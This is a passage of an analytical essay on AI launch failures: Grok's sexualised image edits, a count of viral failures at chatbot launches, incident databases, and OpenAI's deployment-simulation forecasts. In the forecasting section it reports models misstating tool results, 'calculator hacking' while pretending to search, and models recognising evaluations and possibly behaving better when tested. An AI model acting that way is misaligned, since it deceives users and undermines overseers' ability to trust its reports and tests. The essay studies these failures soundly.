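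The figures are closer than they seem. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, and 81% of its 53% is 43%, close to the Times's 41%. Even the lowest estimate is far higher than the 43,000 videos hosted at its 2023 peak by Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people.

### What X, xAI and Musk did

On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on its site to paying subscribers. (The Times dates this to 8 January, perhaps because of the time difference.) Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for non-subscribers. In AI Forensics' data, subscribers made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards.

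On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the change did not cover the Grok assistant elsewhere on X, and that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could apparently still get pictures of real people in swimwear. The Times found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still produce pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

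Removing what Grok had already posted was also slow. According to Engadget, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and people could still open images from deleted posts with a direct link.

Musk and X put the responsibility on users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and an X spokesperson repeated this to TechSpot. Musk later said he knew of "literally zero" nude images of minors, The Quint reported. This claim is narrower than it sounds, because most of what CCDH counted as sexualised was not necessarily nude. In a statement quoted by Taylor Wessing, he also wrote that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected. Such hacking may explain a few cases, but it can't explain millions of images that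 people got by asking plainly.

Grok's own account was more apologetic, posting that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). But a chatbot will write an apology if a user asks for one, so such a post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

The publicity may have done X some good. On 6 January, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

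### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. By 14 October, when it last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It had reached no findings and planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

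The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom's page does not include this finding, so it probably came from Reuters' own test. It is consistent with International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026).

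The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. X had published three annual risk reports, but according to Vergnolle none assessed Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the old ones.

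French authorities and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

### What a better filter would have changed

| Failure | What a better filter could have done | What came from product design |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Excluded jokes and satire as sources | A single answer above the links, presented as Google's own |
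| Gemini's images | Applied the tuning only where a range of people made sense | Little |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Blocked praise of Hitler before it went out | Automatic public replies; orders to match users' tone |
| Grok's image editing | Refused most of the requests | A tool for editing strangers' photographs; results posted under them |

A filter for harmful content would probably have missed the advice to put glue on pizza, since it contains nothing obscene or hateful. Google had to change which sources AI Overviews used and which queries triggered them. By contrast, even a simple classifier can recognise Grok's posts about Hitler, but because Grok posted automatically, any reply the classifier missed would still have gone straight to the public.

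There is good evidence that a basic filter would have stopped most of the abusive images made with Grok's image editing. CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis of 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on 7 January, found that more than half used similar or repeated wording, which X could easily have blocked. CIR had searched by keyword, so its sample probably exaggerates the repetition. But in AI Forensics' data, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13 or 14 January. Some of that fall may have come from the switch to paying users, who may make different requests, but xAI had apparently also strengthened its filters within days.

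A filter alone would not have been enough. If 10% of the 4.6 million images in CCDH's count had still shown people in minimal attire, Grok would have posted 460,000 of them in 11 days. Determined users would also have found ways around the filter. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to identify two workarounds that were already in use.

CIR argues that basic safeguards work, citing the far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana, which have them. That comparison also reflects product design, because people see what those products make only if a user shares it. Grok's website had offered an adult mode since August, and AI Forensics cites a Wired report that the site was producing images and videos far more explicit than anything Grok's account posted on X. But the worldwide outcry came only after Grok began publicly posting millions of milder pictures.

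X automatically published each fake image under the victim's own photograph. Without improving the filter, X could have shown the image only to the user who requested it, or let people opt out of having their pictures edited. Private results would not have protected everyone, since a user could still send a fake image to the victim's classmates or employer.

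## How often a launch produces a viral failure

Tay, AI Overviews and Grok's image editing are famous because they went wrong. A chatbot that launches without trouble gets a few reviews and then little attention, so we can't tell from a list of famous failures how often launches fail. The count below, which is new and fairly rough, also includes quiet launches. Of the 20 launches counted, 10 produced a viral failure.

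### The rules of the count

The count covers text and image generators that opened to the general public from 2016 through 2025. The maker had to be a large company or an AI developer with comparable backing. The product had to work in English and be free to anyone with a suitable device, without an invitation or a long wait. A major new feature counts as a launch, but a new model inside an existing chatbot does not.

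A launch had a viral failure if at least two major news organisations reported a harmful output within 30 days. This leaves out failures that spread only on social media, which are hard to trace years later.

The entries come from well-known coverage, not a systematic search of news archives, so "None" means that no qualifying report is well known. Most of the day counts are approximate.

| Launch | Opened | Days to first major report | How users got the output | Consequence within 30 days |
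|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | March 2016 | 1 | Both elicited and unelicited | Withdrawn |
| Zo, Tay's successor (Microsoft) | December 2016 | None | | |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | 3 | Both | Stayed up |
| DALL-E 2, an image generator (OpenAI) | September 2022 | None | | |
| Galactica, a science chatbot (Meta) | November 2022 | 3 | Both | Withdrawn |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | 7 | Elicited | Stayed up, with patches |
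| My AI (Snap) | April 2023 | 8 | Unelicited | Stayed up |
| Pi, a companion chatbot (Inflection) | May 2023 | None | | |
| Bing Chat, later Copilot (Microsoft) | May 2023 | None | | |
| Bard, later Gemini (Google) | May 2023 | None | | |
| Claude (Anthropic) | July 2023 | None | | |
| Imagine, an image generator (Meta) | December 2023 | None | | |
| Gemini's images of people (Google) | February 2024 | 20 | Unelicited | Feature disabled |
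| Le Chat (Mistral) | February 2024 | None | | |
| Meta AI, in Meta's main apps | April 2024 | None | | |
| AI Overviews (Google) | May 2024 | 9 | Mostly unelicited | Restricted for some searches |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | None | | |
| DeepSeek's chatbot app | January 2025 | 20 | Elicited | Stayed up |
| ChatGPT's new image generator (OpenAI) | March 2025 | 5 | Plain requests for something harmful | Stayed up |
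| Grok's image editing (xAI) | December 2025 | 8 | Plain requests for something harmful | Limited to subscribers, then restricted |

Four of these rows could have been classified differently. My AI's false statement about a user's location was creepy, but not everyone would call it harmful. ChatGPT's image generator made convincing fake Indian identity cards, though a skilled forger could already make them. Claude's launch counts as quiet because most of the coverage focused on ChatGPT, but researchers published automated jailbreaks about two weeks after Claude opened, and these worked to some extent on several chatbots, including Claude. Meta AI told a Facebook group for parents that it had a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. The Associated Press reported this, but the claim was more odd than harmful. The total is 8 failures out of 20 if none of these four cases counts as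 a failure, and 12 if they all do.

Whether the Apple Intelligence failure falls inside the window depends on the choice of launch date. Apple released the feature in the United States in late October 2024. About 46 days later, in mid-December, the BBC complained that an Apple Intelligence notification summary had falsely told users that a murder suspect had shot himself. The count uses the US launch, which puts the failure outside the window. British users had had the feature for only two days, so counting from the British launch would make this one of the fastest failures in the table.

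Bing Chat's launch counts as free of viral failures because its notorious threats to users came during the preview, three months before Microsoft opened it to everyone. A clean launch period can therefore mean only that a product's failures happened during a preview.

### The share and how far it moves

Ten of the 20 launches produced a viral failure, a rate of 50% with a 95% interval of 30% to 70%. The intervals here use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The interval reflects only chance variation and treats the 20 launches as a random sample of all launches, which they aren't.

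| Change to the rules | Launches with a failure | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Only if the company withdrew the product or disabled the feature | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| First report within 7 days | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| Reports within 60 days | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| Only products built into the company's own service with over 100 million users | 4 of 7 | 57% | 25% to 84% |
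| Previews and paid launches also count | 13 of 22 | 59% | 39% to 77% |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5 also count | 10 of 22 | 45% | 27% to 65% |

The stricter outcome makes the biggest difference. Companies withdrew Tay and Galactica, Google disabled Gemini's images of people, and X took Grok's image editing away from most users. In the other six cases, the product stayed available through a month of bad press, sometimes with fixes. Bad publicity at launch is common, but it forces a company to withdraw or restrict the product less than half the time.

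Raising the minimum audience a launch needs to be counted barely changes the share that produced a viral failure. More users should mean more failures, but seven launches are too few to show it. The effect of audience size is also hard to separate from the effect of design, because AI added to a search engine or social network reaches people who didn't choose to try a chatbot.

Including previews and paid launches reclassifies Bing Chat as a failure and adds Grok's first image generator, which was only for subscribers, and OpenAI's video app Sora 2, which initially required an invitation. Both added products produced widely reported harmful outputs within days. The resulting failure rate of 59% is probably too high, because quiet paid launches are even easier to forget than quiet free ones.

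Including new models, however, would lower the share of launches that produced a viral failure. The jailbreaks of Grok 4 and GPT-5 got too little mainstream coverage to count. For instance, OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* lists five articles, all from technology or security sites. Adding only those two models makes little difference, but AI companies release new models often. If 40 others had come out without a viral failure, the share would fall to 10 of 62, or 16%.

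Users usually jailbreak new products within days, but only half of these launches made major news in their first month. Users mainly elicited the outputs in only two of the ten failures, one of which was ChatGPT's. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022) describes how Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, got ChatGPT to call only white men good scientists by asking for a computer program instead of an opinion. That trick would hardly have been news by 2025. A company worried about headlines may therefore gain more from testing ordinary requests than from stopping another jailbreak, though ten cases are limited evidence for this.

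### Why 50% is probably too high

Nobody keeps a register of AI launches. A list compiled from well-known coverage will overstate the share that failed, because failures are easier to remember than quiet launches. If the list misses 20 quiet launches and no failures, the true failure share is 25%.

The people who decide which features are "major" also tend to know already how each launch went. They might not have counted Gemini's images of people as a separate launch if the feature had worked. A fairer method would be to list the launches before looking at the news, for example from companies' product announcements, and then search the same outlets for each one.

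The launches aren't independent either. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI account for 13 of the 20, and companies learn from their mistakes. Nine months after Tay, Microsoft released Zo on Kik, a private messaging app with no public timeline for trolls to fill. A reporter did get Zo to call the Quran violent, but well after its launch period.

Finally, the newest launch in the table is from December 2025, so the table can't show whether the stronger filters of 2026 have made failures rarer. Also, 18 of the 20 launches happened within a period of less than three and a half years, when chatbots were still a novelty to journalists.

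### What incident databases leave out

Two public databases collect far more cases than this. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news automatically and uses language models to identify incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have.

AI incident databases are fairly good at catching viral failures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages an event must pass through before it enters a database: someone has to notice the harm, blame it on AI, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report. The paper's example of an event very likely to get through is a shocking output from an American chatbot that goes viral and draws a public statement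 from the chatbot's maker.

The databases lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate, because they don't record launches without incidents or how many people used each product. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' financial filings, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Google's owner, Alphabet. That might reflect OpenAI's safety work, but it could as easily reflect ChatGPT's very large audience. Such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to the study.

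Incidents also differ too much in scale to be a good unit for counting. The AI Incident Database has a single entry, with 11 news reports attached, for users getting around ChatGPT's filters after its launch. The OECD's monitor has one entry for the Grok 4 jailbreak, which was a security company's test, and another for the millions of sexualised images Grok produced. A total that gives these entries the same weight is not a good measure of harm. The number of reports attached to an entry doesn't help much either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that one energetic volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident, so the number is a poor measure of press attention.

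Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 were safety tests, and three combined many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. They estimated that there were about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations behind those 12 entries.

Most entries in the AI Incident Database have nothing to do with chatbot launches. The database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) puts only 11 of them in the group for chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. Another 27 involved scams and impersonation, and 18 involved robots, driverless vehicles and other physical systems. Atherton, who edits the database, warns that the size of a group doesn't show how often such incidents happen. One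 large group came from Kosovo because he noticed some faked election videos there and then looked for older cases.

The OECD's automated system has different problems. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. On 4 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, caused by investors' fears about AI and encryption. The next day it listed a speech by the head of MI6 as a hazard. Policymakers may have good reason to follow such events, but entries like these make the total useless as a count of product failures.

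### What a rise in incidents can mean

Counts of AI incidents are rising quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022. The report also cites the OECD's monitor, which recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, equivalent to about 3,900 a year.

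There is no final figure for 2026 yet. The AI Incident Database numbers its entries in order. The last number was 1361 at the end of January, according to Atherton, and at least 1828 by mid-November, so the database added about 467 entries in nine and a half months. Some of these concern events from earlier years, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 362. The OECD's running total, which includes hazards, grew from 14,530 when Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper to about 19,660 in early December.

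Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how likely people are to report them, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. Only the last is about safety, and the count can rise while that rate falls.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth of harm from AI with the growth of its use. Its harm index, which combines the AI Incident Database's count with lawsuits and companies' own reports of banned accounts and removed content, grew by roughly 100% a year from 2023 to 2025. Its use index, based on things like user numbers and business spending, grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years.

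If use grew 350% between 2024 and 2025, to 4.5 times its earlier level, while the AI Incident Database's count grew by 55%, then recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about two thirds. Changes in reporting, rather than safer products, could account for much of that fall. If an incident also became only a third as likely to reach the database, the real rate did not fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine. Atherton, however, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*), and nobody knows which effect is larger.

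The only comparison Trout and colleagues could make within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's index of content removals and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so the index fell by only about 12% relative to messages. Even this drop is hard to interpret, because a company that gets better at finding bad content will report more of it.

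The OECD's monitor also shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news. This corrects for growth in AI coverage, but more articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share, even if chatbots were no safer.

New reporting laws are unlikely to provide the missing figures. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers, and doesn't require the reports to be public. The EU's rules cover more companies, but EU authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports they receive. Under either set of rules, companies probably wouldn't have to report a chatbot insulting a celebrity, and they wouldn't have to report a launch without incidents.

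## Forecasting failure rates before release

Incident databases record only failures that have already happened. A company with a popular chatbot can forecast a new model's failures before release, because it has millions of past conversations and can test how the new model would have answered them. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, published a test of the method that compared its forecasts with ChatGPT's actual failure rates.

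### Replaying old conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The simulation has six steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2. It keeps the conversation up to each message and deletes everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of failure.
4. OpenAI adds anything new to its list of failures and fixes the instructions for grading each one.
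5. A grader counts the failures. If 40 of 100,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 40 per 100,000.
6. After the release, the same grader reads a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

The grader is another language model, GPT-5 Thinking. Its instructions have to stay the same, or OpenAI could make a forecast look good by changing what counts as a failure. But keeping them the same also hides the grader's mistakes, because if it wrongly flags the same share of harmless replies before and after release, the forecast will match the outcome even though both are too high. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its grader's verdicts, which is slightly different from predicting harm.

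The usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's set, Challenging Prompts, comes from real conversations in which earlier models did badly. It is useful for comparing models, but OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

Models can also recognise many tests, and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various conversations came from tests or real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each of six groups of conventional tests. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.1% of simulated ones, so the simulated conversations looked about as natural as the real ones. This advantage may not last. In a simulation of coding tasks in September 2026, OpenAI found signs in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76%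 in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

### How often ChatGPT failed

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. It excludes users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and conversations with attached files.

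The paper covers 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI disallows, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The table gives the actual rates per 100,000 replies for nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content, which Challenging Prompts also covers.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
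| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
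| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4's nine rates add up to 274 per 100,000, so at most 0.27% of its replies contained any of the nine kinds of output. Help with crime became rarer from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, while sexual content, harassment and hate became more common. Some of these changes may reflect what users asked for. The rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than they changed between models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the system prompt.

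### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast before a release is whether a failure will become more or less common. Over the three changes of model, 13 of the rates in the table rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). When the researchers included the kinds of failure that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

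The gap between 92% and 54% is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where all four models had perfect scores, so the test could not show a change in either direction. It is fair to count those misses, since a test that every model passes is a poor test. Without extremism, though, simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7, a difference that could easily be luck.

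GPT-5.4 is the only model for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes, and it accounts for just four of the 13 cases. Simulation predicted all four correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted two. The team made its forecasts for the other nine cases retrospectively.

### Predicting the rates themselves

The researchers publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. They describe this as before the release, though OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model had been out for six weeks. They scored these later forecasts, which were blind because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. However, OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model.

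Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three models. OpenAI's blog post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

Much of that correlation exists because some failures are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5, and anyone could guess which is more common without a simulation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and actual rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 either way.

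The main test Williams and colleagues had set was whether simulation would forecast failures better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later counted. On average, simulation did no better (p = 0.66). It scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, about as many as expected by chance.

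| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

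The first row shows the method's best result. False statements about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. The poor results in the next two rows more than offset this in the overall score.

In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

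Simulation was more accurate than GPT-5.2's rates for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. OpenAI's blog post reports this comparison only for the first group. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% but mentions neither the failed test nor the 21-fold error. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a company can't tell in advance where simulation will do better. But a company that assumes no change will never get a warning, so even an unreliable simulation has some value.

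The forecasts also tended to be too low, which is the more dangerous error because a company relying on them would have expected a safer model than it got. Across the 11 kinds of disallowed content, eight forecasts were too low and two were too high.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the model's actual rates, apart from chance, so a large difference indicates a fault in the simulation. Such faults explained most of the biggest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault, since corrected, was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product. Tools remain a problem, because a web search may return different results a month later.

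### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't read ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations that people have agreed to publish. Researchers collected about a million of these in 2023 and 2024 for a dataset called WildChat, offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for the transcripts. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

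The forecasts from WildChat conversations, which were two or three years old, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. This is better than one might expect from conversations that old.

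Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can reveal that a false statement was deliberate. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for the non-content failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, covers five OpenAI models and shows where WildChat is weakest. For six kinds of failure that mostly involve tools or longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure probably exaggerates the difference, because it comes from raw ratios, which become enormous when a sample contains hardly any failures. But WildChat is still a poor match for such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

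Researchers can also use a public collection to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented, high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

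### Published forecasts

In a forum post about their paper, Williams and colleagues argue that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has published some of these forecasts, but scoring them after release has been harder.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6, which is 85% lower. Most of that drop probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment, because the July card also predicted that the new model would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. It found only two significant changes, a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health.

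Even those two changes are uncertain. OpenAI used a threshold that about one comparison in ten would pass by chance, and it didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The forecasts in both cards also cover what the model would write before any separate classifier could block it, so users should see fewer failures than forecast.

OpenAI could have used the July card to check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the actual rates, but said it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. It promised to make such checks a priority. At that point, GPT-5.4 was the only one of these models for which OpenAI had made blind forecasts and then checked them.

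The only simulation in the September GPT-6 Astra card covers coding work by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and counted 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. For harmful content in chats, the card reports results on Challenging Prompts. The table of contents of OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also lists Challenging Prompts under model safety, but lists no forecast there.

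Some other companies have published failure rates measured after release, including Anthropic for Claude and Snap for My AI. Those rates describe past use, so they don't test whether anyone can forecast failures. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' failures, since the conversations in WildChat were with older ChatGPT models and may work best for OpenAI.

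### Why a good forecast can miss a viral failure

Deployment simulation forecasts how a model will behave in ordinary use. This is relevant to bad press because users were mainly responsible for eliciting the output in only two of the ten viral failures counted earlier. For instance, if Google had replayed requests from an older image generator through Gemini, it might have noticed that Gemini drew historical soldiers inaccurately.

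Rare failures are much harder to catch. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take about 30 million conversations without the failure. But if 800 million people each have one conversation in a week, the failure will happen about 80 times. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the bias, which addresses the same problem as extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities.

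Replays also can't test how a new model handles an attacker who adapts. Someone trying to jailbreak the model would adjust each message to its answers, but in a replay the new model writes only the last reply, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. Replays might also miss a chatbot that gradually turns hostile, as Bing did in long sessions, if a calmer model wrote the earlier replies. Preliminary experiments with several new replies in a row didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but their aim was to estimate overall rates.

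Past conversations don't include the users that a new launch or contest will attract, or the tricks those users will invent. They also don't show how people will use a new feature. A replay of Grok's logs from autumn 2025 might have shown that it complied with requests to undress women, but not that millions of images would follow once X added an editing button. Google's tests of AI Overviews included real search traffic, which is close to a replay, and still missed the answer about eating rocks.

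Even a perfect forecast of a common failure's rate does little to predict headlines. At GPT-5.4's actual rate, a billion replies would include 634,000 cases of harassment, and hardly any would become news. A new kind of failure is more likely to spread, so the audit in step 3 may matter more than the forecast rates.

The only evidence for the audit is that, in retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But calculator hacking was the most frequent misbehaviour in the study and so the easiest to find. The researchers later audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found nothing new. They assumed that the audit would detect any failure that occurred at least ten times, but a single strange reply can go viral, and such an audit could easily miss it.

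## What a launch incident says about the safety team

A bad launch may be evidence that a company's safety team was careless, but it isn't proof, because even a careful audit can miss the one strange reply that makes headlines. People were already arguing about how strong that evidence is in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT launched.

### The argument about ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's first day, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote that OpenAI probably thought it was trying hard but had nobody on the team who was really creative about breaking things, let alone as creative as "the combined internet". He said ChatGPT took a day to jailbreak once something smarter than the team looked at it.

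Paul Christiano, who had earlier run a language model safety team at OpenAI, wrote the main reply in the comments under Mowshowitz's collection of jailbreaks. He thought Yudkowsky badly misunderstood how such companies work. The attacks were easy to find, and OpenAI had warned in its launch post that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Christiano couldn't see why OpenAI would write that if it hadn't seen examples. He guessed, fairly confidently, that the staff knew about such prompts and released ChatGPT anyway. He acknowledged that Twitter users had probably found more amusing attacks than OpenAI had, and perhaps more reliable ones.

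Christiano also thought that releasing a model with weak filters made sense. Most of what the jailbreakers obtained could be found with a web search, so the extra harm was small. A filter that took effort to get around was mostly enough if OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid bad press and to avoid nudging ordinary users in bad directions. A public failure would also attract researchers to the problem. He saw some truth in the argument that companies release early to learn from users who break their models, but he suspected that OpenAI overstated it to justify shipping faster. He thought that if the release was a mistake, it was mostly because it added to the hype about AI.

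Yudkowsky reasonably replied that OpenAI's warning was so vague that it would have been true whether the model failed once a month or whenever a user asked for a poem. He doubted that anybody at OpenAI had written down a prediction specific enough to be wrong, and he expected the staff to convince themselves afterwards that they had foreseen what happened.

Yudkowsky had another reason for thinking that the jailbreaks had surprised OpenAI. ChatGPT repeatedly denied having abilities that it showed when asked differently, and he inferred that its trainers believed their training had worked. Other commenters thought this very unlikely, because the people who trained ChatGPT knew that such training doesn't remove an ability. They suggested that OpenAI had trained the model to admit a few real limits, such as being unable to browse the web, and that the model had overgeneralised. Yudkowsky later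 moved towards their explanation of the denials.

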